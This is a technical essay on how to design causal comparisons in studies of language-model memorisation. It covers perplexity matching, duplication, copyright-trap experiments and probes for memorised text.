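*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* reports an experiment that separates confounders from consequences of memorisation. The research team generated sequences with Llama 2 7B, varying the sampling temperature so that some were ordinary and others very strange. They sorted the sequences into ten bands by their perplexity under the same model, from 1–11 up to 91–101, and inserted each sequence into a different book 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. CroissantLLM, a new model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these books as part of a dataset of 3 trillion tokens. The team kept similar sequences out of training as controls.

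To distinguish inserted sequences from controls, the team divided CroissantLLM's loss on each sequence by Llama 2's loss. Detection scored 0.748, where 0.5 is chance, for sequences of 100 tokens with 1,000 copies. The score rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable, and its correlation with unpredictability across the ten predictability bands was 0.715. Sequences of 50 tokens with 100 copies were almost undetectable, at 0.521.

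Surprising sequences were therefore easier to detect after training. Differences in duplication cannot explain this, because the team chose the number of copies. However, each band contained only 50 inserted sequences and 50 controls for a given length and number of copies. Changing a text's perplexity also requires changing its words, so the more surprising sequences probably contained rarer tokens. Dividing by a small reference loss may also make the score noisier for predictable text, which would lower detection even if the model had memorised it equally well.

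#### Why extraction studies point the other way

Studies of extractable sequences tend to find that predictable text is memorised more. One reason is that detection and extraction depend on different quantities. If Llama 2's loss is close to L0, the detection score is approximately:

L1 / L0 = (L0 − M) / L0 = 1 − M / L0

The score therefore reflects the share of the original loss that training removed, whereas exact reproduction depends on how low the loss is after training (L1). Suppose training lowers the loss on a strange sequence from 4.4 to 3.5 nats, or about 20%. This drop may be easy to detect, but the sequence still has a perplexity of 33, so the model is very unlikely to recite it. If the loss on a predictable passage falls from 0.5 to 0.45 nats, the drop is only 10%, but the model may well reproduce the passage exactly. The shuffled sequences of Huang and colleagues followed the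 same pattern.

Duplication can also link low perplexity to memorisation. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* finds that passages with more copies in the Pile have lower perplexity under both Llama 2 and CroissantLLM. Extraction studies would therefore find this link even if predictability had no effect of its own. The paper states at one point that low perplexity makes these passages easier to memorise, which contradicts its main result. It adds that both models may have seen the most common passages in other datasets, so memorisation may also have lowered those passages' perplexity.

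Predictability thus appears to affect memorisation, but the direction of the effect depends on how memorisation is defined. The memorised group will tend to contain easier text than the controls if "memorised" means extractable, but harder text if it means a large M, because easy text has little loss to remove. Predictability is a confounder under both definitions, but it may bias an unmatched comparison in opposite directions.

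#### Random exposure

Random assignment removes this confounding. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), with fewer texts at the higher counts. A text's properties could not influence its number of copies, so no back-door path leads from exposure to activations. Researchers could compare inserted texts with zero-copy texts from the same source without matching on perplexity.

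This advantage lasts only while researchers keep all the inserted texts in the comparison. If they keep only the texts that the model can recite, predictability is again linked to exposure, because among passages with 16 copies the model is more likely to recite the predictable ones. Exact reproduction is a collider, since it depends on both exposure and predictability, and most studies of activations begin by selecting on it.

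### Three questions about activations

Whether to match on L0 or L1 depends on what researchers want to know about the activations.

#### The total effect of memorisation

To find out how memorising a passage changes a model's activations on it, researchers need to match on L0, because predictability affects both sides of the comparison. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* gives the extreme example of a passage that repeats "lorem ipsum" over and over, which a model could predict perfectly from the context alone. The passage would pass an extraction test, but its activations would mostly reflect repetition.

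L0 is a valid matching variable because training on the passage cannot affect it, but matching on it alone may not be enough. A repetitive passage and a common proverb can have the same L0 for different reasons and produce different activations, so researchers may also need to match on the type of text.

Researchers should not match memorised and control text on L1, because L1 is a consequence of the activations. Any internal change that helps the model predict a passage also lowers L1, so matching on it selects controls that resemble the memorised passages in the property being studied.

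#### The effect apart from output confidence

Other researchers want to know whether memorised text differs from other text that the model predicts just as confidently, so they deliberately hold confidence fixed. Confidence can be a mediator here. For instance, early layers may determine the next token, and this may change how later layers behave. When a model generates text, its output at one position also becomes its input at the next, so its earlier output probabilities can affect later activations. This feedback is absent when researchers feed in the true text.

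Final perplexity is a consequence of the model's internal confidence, so matching on perplexity controls for that confidence only partly. Cinelli and colleagues give a formula for this case in linear models. If memorisation correlates at 0.7 with internal confidence, and confidence correlates at 0.9 with a perplexity measure, adjusting for that measure still leaves about 32% of the effect that passes through confidence.

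A more serious problem is that predictability affects both confidence and activations, so matching on confidence opens the path memorisation → confidence ← predictability → activations. Matching on predictability too would usually solve this. But if memorisation is defined as the fall in loss, M = L0 − L1, then passages with the same predictability (L0) and confidence (L1) also have the same M, which leaves no difference in memorisation to study.

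*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) gives a general condition for linear models under which a regression coefficient measures only the effect that does not pass through the adjusted variables. The condition fails when the regression adjusts for a variable that the outcome directly affects, because adjusting for other variables cannot block the arrow between the two.

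Matching on L1 is still useful for the narrower purpose of comparing text that the model predicts well because of memorisation with text that it predicts well for other reasons. If a probe can distinguish the two, it must be using something other than the overall level of confidence. That may be memorisation, rare words or another feature of inherently difficult text.

#### The components that cause exact reproduction

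To find out which components a model needs to recite a passage, researchers can switch off an attention head or alter its output. This intervention is now the treatment, and the outcome is whether the model still recites the passage. The researchers decide when to intervene, so there are no back-door paths from the intervention to the outcome.

Loss measured after the intervention is part of the effect. The component influences the output probabilities, which determine the text the model writes under greedy decoding, so comparing only cases with the same output probabilities after the intervention would remove the entire effect.

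The intervention cannot have affected loss measured before it. Researchers testing whether a head matters more for memorised text than for other text have good reason to match the two groups on L1 in the intact model. Without matching, the groups would start from different levels of confidence, and a confident prediction can withstand more disturbance than an uncertain one. But matching on L1 leaves a difference in L0, so a head may appear important for memorisation when the model actually needs it for difficult text.

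### Duplication

The number of copies of a passage in the training data strongly predicts memorisation, because training on those copies is how the model memorises the passage. This makes it a poor variable to match on if the question is how training on a passage 100 times changes the activations, since a control with the same number of copies has received the same treatment.

Matching on duplication compares memorised passages with other passages that appeared equally often in the training data. The remaining differences in memorisation must come from other sources, such as predictability, rare words, the timing of the copies or chance. This comparison is useful, but it does not measure the effect of exposure.

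Matching on duplication may also make other biases worse, which Cinelli and colleagues call bias amplification. This happens when researchers adjust for a variable that affects the treatment but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome, while leaving a confounder uncontrolled. If duplication explains half of the variation in memorisation in a linear model, adjusting for it doubles the bias from any unmatched confounder that is unrelated to duplication. Comparisons that match on frequency but not on predictability, like that of Eichin and colleagues, could have this problem.

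In natural text, duplication and predictability are related because both depend on the type of text. A comparison that leaves duplication unmatched therefore needs good controls for predictability and domain, which block this confounding path without removing variation in duplication, the exposure.

The number of copies is also difficult to define, because a passage can be unique at full length and still consist largely of common text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines text that a model called Comma generated without a prompt, including 1,767 outputs with a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. In 40% of these outputs, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied stretch occurred at least 100 times in the training data. Those 50 tokens occurred only once in 18% of the outputs, whereas the whole stretch occurred only once in 50%.

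Texts with the same number of copies in the training data may also differ in exposure. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies led to less memorisation in a larger training set, and that models could forget text that appeared early in training and did not appear again.

### Other properties of the text

Token rarity is usually a confounder. Rare words directly affect activations, such as those of the attention head that Stoehr and colleagues studied, and may also affect memorisation. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, in a 20-million-parameter model trained on English text, the sequence with the rarest tokens, a string of Japanese words, had the third-highest memorisation score. The model could reproduce the whole sequence from a single token. This is only one example, so it does not show how large the effect is in general.

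*Beyond Frequency* (2025) looks at redundancy, a related property, and classifies about 79% of memorised samples as having low redundancy. This is evidence of an effect only if low-redundancy samples are less common among unmemorised text. Researchers can measure rarity from word counts in the training data, which do not depend on what the model memorised. Researchers who match on both L0 and rarity should check that suitable controls still exist, because the two are closely related.

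Passage length affects both activations and the chance of passing a memorisation test. In the experiment with inserted text, detection of passages inserted 1,000 times rose from 0.557 at 25 tokens to 0.627 at 50 and 0.748 at 100. Some of this increase may be due to less noise in longer sequences. Researchers can avoid the problem by using passages of the same length.

A text's domain, such as code, news or fiction, affects its predictability, its duplication and the model's activations, so domain is also a confounder. Comparing code only with code would have addressed one of the main doubts about Stoehr and colleagues' dataset.

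Whether the perplexity of the opening tokens is a confounder or a consequence of memorisation depends on which model is used to compute it. If that model never trained on the passage, the perplexity is a property of the text and a possible confounder, because unusual openings may help a model recognise what follows. Memorisation may already have lowered the perplexity under the final model, though probably by less than for the continuation, since the first few tokens provide little context for recognising the passage.

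| Variable | Total effect on activations | Effect apart from confidence | Components needed for reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Confounder; match | Confounder, but matching on L0 and L1 together also equalises M | Match to compare text of equal difficulty |
| L1 | Consequence; do not match | Imperfect stand-in for confidence; match for the narrower comparison | Match if measured before the intervention, not after |
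| Opening perplexity, unexposed model | Possible confounder; match | Possible confounder; match | Match when comparing groups |
| Opening perplexity, final model | Possible consequence; avoid | Part of confidence if it affects later activations | Match if measured before the intervention |
| Duplication count | The exposure itself; matching changes the question | The exposure itself; matching changes the question | Useful for choosing passages |
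| Token rarity | Confounder; match | Confounder; match | Match when comparing groups |
| Length | Confounder; keep constant | Confounder; keep constant | Keep constant |
| Domain | Confounder; match | Confounder; match | Match when comparing groups |

### When including and excluding a variable both cause bias

The table rules out matching on L1 when estimating the total effect. This doesn't mean researchers can ignore perplexity, because without a substitute for L1 the groups may still differ in predictability. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) studies the same dilemma in economics.

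Their example is the effect of losing a job on later earnings. Earnings tend to grow differently in different occupations, so researchers want to compare workers in similar ones. But losing a job can also push someone into a worse occupation. If researchers match workers on their current occupation, they treat this change as unrelated to the job loss. But they can't simply ignore occupation, because they would then be comparing people whose earnings would have grown differently even without the job loss.

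Caetano and colleagues show that estimates are generally biased whether researchers include or exclude current occupation as a control. They instead control for the occupation that displaced workers would have had if they had kept their jobs. In the simplest case, this means matching workers on their occupation before the job loss. This is justified if, for example, workers with the same earlier occupation and other recorded characteristics would have had the same distribution of later occupations without displacement. In their data, the new methods gave estimates about 30% smaller than those from including or excluding current occupation.

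L1 corresponds to a worker's current occupation, L0 to the occupation the worker would have had without the job loss, and pre-exposure perplexity to the earlier occupation. The comparison is not exact. Occupation affects earnings, but final perplexity does not affect the activations that produced it, so the case for matching on L1 is weaker than the case for matching on current occupation. The solution also requires measurements from before the treatment, which saved checkpoints can provide for a language model.

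Sometimes researchers have only the final model. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, Rosenbaum (1984) argues that adjusting for a variable measured after the treatment may be advisable if that variable is a plausible substitute for an important earlier one that nobody recorded. For example, test scores from the second year of high school could stand in for scores from before high school.

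The same argument could justify using L1 in place of L0, but only if training changed the loss very little. That may be true of the controls, but training often changed the loss most for the memorised passages. Rosenbaum recommends checking how the conclusions vary under a range of plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on the substitute variable. For a memorised passage with a final loss of 0.2 nats, researchers could assume gains of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 nats and match it in turn with controls whose losses are 0.7, 1.7 and 2.7 nats. If the difference in activations appears at only one of these values, the result depends on an assumption about M that researchers cannot test using the final model.

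## What matching on the studied model's own perplexity does to the comparison

Matching on the studied model's own perplexity pairs each memorised passage with a control that has the same final loss. Final loss is the unexposed loss minus the memorisation gain (L1 = L0 − M), so matching on it also determines how much the two passages differ in difficulty.

### Equal final loss means unequal difficulty

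Write m for a memorised passage and c for its control. If their final losses are equal, then:

L0(m) − M(m) = L0(c) − M(c)

L0(m) − L0(c) = M(m) − M(c)

Matching on L1 pairs hard text that the model memorised with easy text that it did not. When a memorised passage and its control have the same loss, the memorised passage is harder by exactly the difference in their memorisation gains. Suppose training lowered the loss on a paragraph from a novel by 2.80 nats and the loss on a list of numbers by 0.05 nats. If both now have the same loss, the paragraph must have been 2.75 nats harder, which is a perplexity about 16 times as high. A larger pool of controls would not help, because the result follows from the definition of M.

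In practice, researchers accept any control whose loss is within some tolerance of the memorised passage's. The gap in difficulty is then the gap in gain minus the amount by which the control's final loss is higher. If a memorised passage has a gain of 1.9 nats and a final loss of 0.1, and its control has no gain and a loss of 0.6, the memorised passage is still 1.4 nats harder. The model is also still 0.5 nats more confident on it, so the passages differ in both difficulty and the model's confidence. The control will usually have the higher loss, because unmemorised text becomes more common as loss rises.

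Matching on L0 as well does not solve the problem, because passages with the same L0 and L1 also have the same M. Memorised and control text can match exactly on both only if something other than memorisation lowers the control's loss. For example, researchers could put a copy of the control earlier in the prompt so the model can repeat it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a feature A of the activations, such as one neuron's average value over a passage, depends only on memorisation gain and difficulty:

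A = aM + bL0

Here a is the change in the feature per nat of memorisation gain, and b is the change per nat of unexposed loss. In this invented example, the memorised passages have an L0 of 2.0 and a gain of 1.9. The controls have no gain, so their L0 and L1 are equal.

| Group | L0 | M | L1 | Memorised minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passages | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | |
| Unmatched controls | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.9a − b |
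| Controls matched on L0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9a |
| Controls matched on L1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9a + 1.9b |

The true effect of memorisation is 1.9a, the amount by which the feature would change if the model had never trained on these passages. Only the controls matched on L0 give this answer for every value of a and b. Four kinds of feature show what the other comparisons can do:

| What the feature depends on | a | b | Unmatched | Matched on L0 | Matched on L1 |
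|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss only | 1 | −1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Memorisation only | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Predictability only | 0 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Memorisation and difficulty | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The final-loss feature equals M − L0, which is −L1, so it rises whenever the loss falls, for any reason. Memorisation changes it by 1.9, and matching on L1 erases this effect. Matching doesn't change the measured effect on the memorisation-only feature. For the predictability-only feature, where the true effect is zero, matching creates a difference of −1.9, which is a larger error than the 1.0 found without matching. The last feature might be a neuron that responds both to recited text and to rare words. Matching on L1 doubles the apparent effect of memorisation on it.

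Including L1 as a control variable in a regression has the same result. Replacing L0 with L1 + M gives:

A = (a + b)M + bL1

The regression therefore estimates a + b when the researcher wants a. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), a review of matching in statistics, advises against matching on any variable that the treatment may have affected. If controlling for such a variable is critical, it recommends including the variable in the model of the outcome instead. Doing so would not remove the bias in this example.

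Matching on L1 can make the error larger or smaller than leaving the groups unmatched. The error is b times the difference in difficulty between the groups if they are unmatched, and b times the memorisation gain if they are matched on L1. In the example, the difference in difficulty is 1.0 nats and the gain is 1.9, so matching makes the error larger. If the memorised passages were instead templates with an L0 of 0.4 and a gain of 0.3, and the controls still had an L0 of 3.0, matching would reduce the size of the error from 2.6b to 0.3b. Matching works best for text on which training hardly changed the loss, and worst for difficult text with a large gain, which is usually the text that researchers most want to study.

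The example assumes that the feature is linear in M and L0 and that nothing else affects it. Real features may level off as confidence approaches its maximum, or respond only to strong memorisation, and they also depend on topic and vocabulary. These complications would change the numbers in the tables but would not remove the gap in difficulty between passages matched on L1, because that gap does not depend on how the feature behaves.

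*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) balances difficulty instead. Before the main training runs, the researchers measured the perplexity of book excerpts under a model trained only on web text. They then divided the excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, which would appear between 1 and 128 times in training, and balanced the groups on this perplexity. The groups therefore started out about equally difficult, and the balancing did not constrain their final losses.

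### Few controls have an equally low loss

The argument so far has assumed that matching controls exist. They exist only in the range of final loss where both memorised and control text occur, which statisticians call the common support. This range may be very small.

A model reproduces a continuation under greedy decoding only if the correct token is the most probable one at every position. In practice, reproducing a continuation this way nearly guarantees a low loss on it, although the most probable token could in principle have a low probability. In Stoehr and colleagues' data, the recited paragraphs also differed clearly from the others in loss.

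Controls that the model failed to reproduce also have a minimum loss. At one or more positions, another token must have been at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct token had a probability of at most 0.5 and a loss of at least 0.69 nats. Averaged over a 50-token continuation, this is 0.014 nats per token. If the model reproduces a passage with a lower average loss than that, no such control of the same length can match it exactly.

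Above this minimum, matches are possible but unusual. An average loss of 0.1 nats over 50 tokens totals 5 nats, which a single token with a probability of 0.7% would contribute by itself. A control with such a low loss is therefore either easy text throughout or text that the model knows almost word for word. A standard licence with an unfamiliar company name in it is an example of the second kind, and it would be a poor control because the model has memorised most of it. Stoehr and colleagues avoided such cases by leaving out the 586 paragraphs for which the model produced between 11 and 49 correct tokens. A study that matched on low loss would probably have to use paragraphs like these.

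Text from outside the training data avoids this minimum, because a model may reproduce an unseen passage exactly without having memorised it. But this rarely happens with long passages. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 50-token continuations, it reproduced 37 of 5,000 training passages but none of the roughly 5,000 that were genuinely unseen. The true rate for unseen text is therefore probably below 0.06%, so a researcher would probably need to search more than 60,000 unseen passages to find 37 that the model reproduces exactly.

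The model predicted most unseen passages too poorly for them to match memorised text on perplexity. In about 90% of the 50-token controls, at least one correct token was not among the model's 40 most probable choices. Even the best-predicted unseen stretches of novels had a loss of 1.0 nats or more, too high to match a recited paragraph with a loss of 0.1.

*Matching Methods for Causal Inference* says that a variable that almost fully predicts the treatment is a sign of a fundamental problem. Its example is a group of adolescents in which all the heavy drug users are also heavy drinkers, so data on the group cannot separate the effect of drugs from that of alcohol. In long stretches of prose, recitation and low loss are almost as closely tied as heavy drug use and heavy drinking are in that group.

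### Which passages remain after matching

Controls with very low loss tend to be text with one obvious continuation, such as numbered lists, repeated phrases, standard notices and computer code. Prashanth and colleagues give examples that a model can complete by following a pattern, such as a list of consecutive Turkish football seasons and a series of web-page checkboxes whose values rise by one. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that code has a low loss because it has fewer possible continuations. Matching on L1 can therefore change the type of text in the control group as well as its difficulty.

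Requiring both passages to be the same type of text can instead exclude the passages with the largest gains. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, all with a final loss of 0.1 nats. Of these, 300 are templates with a gain of 0.3 nats and 700 are prose with a gain of 2.9. Suppose also that templates are the only unmemorised text with a loss this low. If researchers match on loss alone, every prose passage gets a template as its control. If they also match on type of text, the 700 prose passages drop out. The average gain in the memorised group falls from 2.12 nats to 0.3, so the study now covers only passages that the model would have predicted well without memorising them.

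The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Optimal Multilevel Matching in Clustered Observational Studies* (2014), which examines the effectiveness of private schools, explains that restricting an analysis to comparable cases changes what it estimates. The result then applies only to cases that might or might not have received the treatment. For memorised text, these would be passages that the model only just recites or only just fails to recite.

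*Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics* (2013) adds that discarding cases can change the answer when the treatment affects some cases more than others. It recommends comparing the discarded cases with the rest. A study of memorisation could do this by reporting how many memorised passages had no match, and how their loss, number of copies and type of text differed from those of the matched passages.

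The passages that remain may also be less completely memorised. *Beyond Frequency* gives some indirect evidence. It measures the share of adjacent token pairs in the true continuation that also appear in a Pythia model's output, and calls a sequence memorised if that share is above 0.5. Within the memorised group for Pythia 12B, the average share rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the repetition count went from 0 to 60, and fell only from 0.80 to 0.71 between the least and most frequent tokens. But it fell sharply as perplexity rose, as it did in the non-memorised group. If matching removes the memorised passages with the lowest perplexity, it may therefore remove those that the model reproduces most completely.

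This evidence is only weakly relevant to matching. The perplexity appears to be that of the prompt, whereas recitation depends on the perplexity of the continuation. The researchers also grouped the sequences by score before comparing their scores, which limits how far the memorised group's average can vary. They did not compare memorised and control sequences of equal perplexity.

### How duplication affects the overlap

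The most direct evidence on where matching is feasible comes from Prashanth and colleagues. They grouped sequences by the number of duplicates in the training data, and then compared the perplexities of memorised and non-memorised sequences under Pythia 12B within each group. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of memorised sequences with perplexity x, and Q(x) is the share of non-memorised sequences with that perplexity. The divergence is large when memorised sequences have perplexities that are rare among non-memorised ones, so it also indicates how difficult matching would be. A divergence of 3 nats, for instance, would mean that a memorised sequence's perplexity is typically about 20 times as common among memorised sequences as among non-memorised ones.

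The divergence was highest for sequences with 6 duplicates. For highly duplicated sequences, the two distributions were nearly identical, and perplexity no longer helped predict which sequences the model had memorised. Prashanth and colleagues therefore used 6 duplicates as the boundary of their "recitation" category. They tried boundaries just above 1 and just above 10, but these generally did no better at predicting memorisation.

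They do not explain the pattern in detail. A plausible reason is that with a handful of copies, the model learns some sequences well enough to recite them and hardly learns others, so the groups are far apart in perplexity. With hundreds of copies, it would predict almost all the sequences well, including those it fails to recite.

The way they counted duplicates may contribute, because they counted copies of the 32-token continuation regardless of the preceding text. A common notice can follow many different openings, so the model may mispredict its first token and then predict the other 31 almost perfectly. If the first token had a probability of 5%, the sequence would fail the extraction test even though the average loss over the continuation would be only about 0.09 nats.

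Matching on L1 is thus most feasible for highly duplicated text, where it is least necessary because the groups already have similar perplexities. A difference in overall confidence is therefore unlikely to explain a difference in their activations. But the controls have also appeared many times in training, and they probably have large memorisation gains too. Comparing the groups can help explain why the model reproduces one familiar text exactly and makes mistakes on another, but it cannot show much about how memorised text differs from text that the model has not memorised.

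Matching is harder for text with few copies. Prashanth and colleagues counted about 250,000 sequences memorised by Pythia 12B, 13% of the total, that had fewer than 6 duplicates and did not follow a simple template. They suggest that privacy research may need to focus on this category, because a model might reveal personal information that appeared only a few times in its training data. Another 84% were in the recitation category, but these may not all be easy to match, since the category starts where the divergence is highest.

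Results from Wei and colleagues seem to show the opposite pattern. They tested how well loss alone separates texts that they had inserted into the training data from similar texts that they had left out. The scores below are for their model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Each is the chance that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random text that was left out:

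| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A score of 0.5 means that loss does not separate the groups, and 1.0 means that the groups do not overlap. Here the overlap disappears as the number of copies rises, while in the Pythia data it returns. The results differ because the two studies used different controls. Prashanth and colleagues compared sequences with the same number of duplicates, so their controls for highly duplicated text were highly duplicated too. Wei and colleagues used controls that had no copies in the training data. Highly duplicated text is therefore easy to match only with other text that appears many times in the training data.

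The inserted texts also show that matching on L1 is of little use when exposure is assigned at random, where researchers don't need it anyway. Matches are plentiful for texts inserted once, which are hardly memorised, but almost none exist for texts inserted 64 times, where memorisation is strong.

### How far the case for matching holds

The best reason to match on L1 is that ordinary confidence can otherwise be mistaken for memorisation. A model's activations contain information about how certain its next prediction is, and some of that information will be common to any well-predicted text. A probe could therefore distinguish recited paragraphs from unmatched controls by detecting confidence, and researchers might wrongly call it a memorisation detector. For example, confidence can largely explain the difference in gradient sizes that Stoehr and colleagues measured.

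Matching on L0 does not address this objection. In the worked example, the feature that depends only on final loss still differs by 1.9 between groups matched on L0. Memorisation causes this difference, but the feature would respond equally to an easy passage that the model had never seen. Researchers who claim to have found a signal specific to memorised text need to rule this out. If the difference disappears when they match on L1, it no longer supports their claim. If it remains, the model's overall confidence cannot explain it.

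This defence works only for the claim that a feature distinguishes memorised text from other text with an equally low loss. It doesn't show that memorisation is responsible for the difference. In the worked example, all the memorised passages have an L0 of 2.0 and all the controls matched on L1 have an L0 of 0.1, so a probe that detected only difficulty would classify every passage correctly.

Matching on average loss still leaves some difference in confidence between the groups. A control that the model failed to recite has at least one position where another token was at least as probable as the correct one, and a recited passage has no such position. A probe with access to activations at every position could therefore tell the groups apart by detecting a single uncertain prediction.

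A result of zero is also difficult to interpret. Memorisation may not affect the feature, or it may affect it only by lowering the loss. Controls from outside the training data can help distinguish these cases. Their M is zero, so their L0 equals their L1, and plotting the feature against loss among them gives an estimate of b. If the feature clearly varies with loss among the controls but does not differ between groups matched on L1, then a must equal −b in the linear model, so memorisation does change the feature. The size of the change remains unknown, because calculating it requires M for the memorised passages.

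Reporting the unmatched comparison alongside the matched one gives similar information. In the worked example, the difference in the memorisation-only feature is 1.9 in both comparisons, while the difference in the predictability-only feature changes from 1.0 without matching to −1.9 with it. A change of sign like this would suggest that the matched result reflects difficulty. The check assumes that both comparisons use the same memorised passages, so it is unreliable if many of them have no match.

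For GPT-Neo 125M, matching on L1 would probably remove most of the difference in gradient size between memorised and control paragraphs, but it would not settle whether memorisation explains the shift towards lower layers. Many of the low-loss controls would be code, and Dentan and colleagues found that lower layers matter most for text that a model can guess. The controls might therefore show the same shift as the memorised paragraphs, or a stronger one, even if the model stores the memorised paragraphs in its lower layers.

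## Testing whether a memorisation signal is more than confidence

Researchers may want to know whether a model represents memorised text differently from other text that it predicts equally well. Of the three causal questions about activations, only this one requires holding confidence fixed. A signal that remains under this control supports a separate representation of memorisation if differences in difficulty or style do not explain it. If the signal disappears, memorisation may still have caused it by raising the model's confidence.

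Confidence can mean either how concentrated the model's predictions are or how low the loss is on the token that actually comes next. Researchers measure concentration with the probability of the top token or with entropy (how widely the probabilities are spread). If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and is correct, the loss is about 0.1 nats. If it is wrong, the loss is at least 2.3 nats, although the predictions are just as concentrated. The two measures agree on recited text but can differ on controls, and matching on perplexity equalises only the loss.

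### Confident text as a negative example

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons in Pythia 1B that respond to memorised text. Slonski collected 100 passages from sources such as speeches, the Bible, licences and nursery rhymes, and kept only passages that the model predicted with very high confidence. Slonski paired each one with a passage of similar style and length that the model had not memorised, so a famous speech might go with an obscure one. The pairs supplied 10,000 hand-labelled tokens, half of them memorised. The two groups are roughly matched on style and length but not on confidence, because Slonski required high confidence only for the memorised passages.

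Slonski ranked activations by how well they separated memorised text from style-matched controls, using the difference between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. Among the layer outputs, activation 1668 consistently ranked at the top. At layer 13, its value correlates at about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top prediction, and it is low on text repeated from earlier in the prompt as well as on memorised text. Slonski concludes that it encodes certainty in general, so it is not specific to memorisation.

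To find a neuron more specific to memorisation, Slonski added samples that the model predicts confidently for other reasons (repetition, knowledge retrieval and pattern matching) and labelled them "not memorised". A neuron that tracked only certainty would wrongly classify these samples as memorised. Slonski chose neuron 1857 in the feed-forward component of layer 10 as the most reliable. Adding the confident samples is the only step in the study that deals directly with confidence, but the paper does not report how many there were or how accurately the neuron classified them. Slonski also did not match the model's confidence on these samples numerically to its confidence on the memorised passages.

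#### What the 99.9% accuracy measures

Slonski then used this neuron to label one million memorised and one million unmemorised tokens in SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. Probes trained on these labels reached 99.9% accuracy. Since the labels came from the neuron, this figure measures agreement with the neuron, not with an independent record of what the model had memorised. Accuracy was already very high at layer 3, well before the model computes the neuron's value, so the probes did not simply read that value. But the unmemorised tokens came from randomly selected text, and Slonski acknowledges that the probes may have relied on differences in the kind of text.

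In a further test, Slonski used memorised and unmemorised samples from the same kinds of source, and accuracy remained near 100%. This makes style an unlikely explanation, but confidence is still a possible one. The model's average loss was 0.15 nats on the memorised speeches and 1.7 nats on unmemorised speeches that Slonski had reworded, even after the model had read five other reworded versions of the same speech.

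Slonski also examined 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorised although their average loss was above 2 nats. Of these, 79.2% were mostly memorised text with a few very surprising tokens, such as a standard notice with a new company name. In a 20-token sequence, four tokens with a loss of 10 nats each are enough to produce an average of 2, even if the model predicts the other 16 perfectly. The model is still confident at most positions in these sequences, so their high average loss does not show that the probe detects something other than confidence.

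Another 10.6% were calls to action such as "Click here to", and 7.4% were disclaimers. Slonski does not consider these truly memorised and suggests that their standard wording misled the model. If so, the signal partly tracks stock phrasing, which is neither confidence nor memory of a particular text.

To reduce such errors, Slonski trained another probe to predict a score based on loss. Unmemorised tokens had a score of 0, and the score for memorised tokens was:

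score = (1 − min(loss, 2) / 2)²

A memorised token with a loss of 0.1 nats scores 0.90, and one with a loss of 1 nat scores 0.25. The probe's average value on the misclassified sequences fell from 0.91 to 0.27. But this probe learns to detect confidence in the correct token, so it cannot help establish whether memorisation is more than confidence.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When Slonski put five memorised speeches before an unmemorised one, the original probe's reading on the unmemorised speech rose from 0.2 to 52.0 at layer 9 and from 0 to 25.1 at layer 15, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's predictions hardly changed, so a change in confidence probably cannot explain the rise. But the model had not memorised this speech, so the probe may respond partly to signs that a text is famous, at least for the first 20 or so tokens. After that, the readings typically fell to zero.

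### Copying from the prompt as a control

A model can predict a passage it has never trained on if the prompt contains a copy. It does this largely through induction heads, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes as attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it there. The standard test for them uses a sequence of random tokens repeated once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, the best possible average loss on the first half is 10.8 nats. On the second half the loss can fall almost to zero, although the model's weights contain no memory of the sequence.

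Copying could therefore provide controls with low loss and no memorisation gain. It also avoids the gap in difficulty that matching on final loss otherwise creates, because here the prompt lowers the control's loss. A researcher could take an unseen passage that is about as difficult as the memorised one was before training, and measure activations on its second appearance in the prompt. There are four cases to compare:

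| | No copy in the prompt | Copy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | Low loss, from memory | Low loss, from memory, copying or both |
| Unseen passage of similar difficulty | High loss | Low loss, from copying |

Comparing the memorised passage without a copy to the unseen passage with one can equalise both difficulty and confidence. But the model then copies only in the unseen group, and copying has its own mechanisms. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies some heads that copy individual tokens and others that copy meaning, and reports that models can no longer copy verbatim when the token-copying heads are switched off. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting copying rather than memorisation.

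Steering experiments also suggest that copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights work differently. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, added vectors to models' activations to make them answer questions from one source or the other. They could induce copying by intervening at various places in the input, but restoring recall was more fragile and depended strongly on intervening at particular tokens. They tested recall of facts rather than verbatim recitation, so their results are only indirect evidence about memorised passages.

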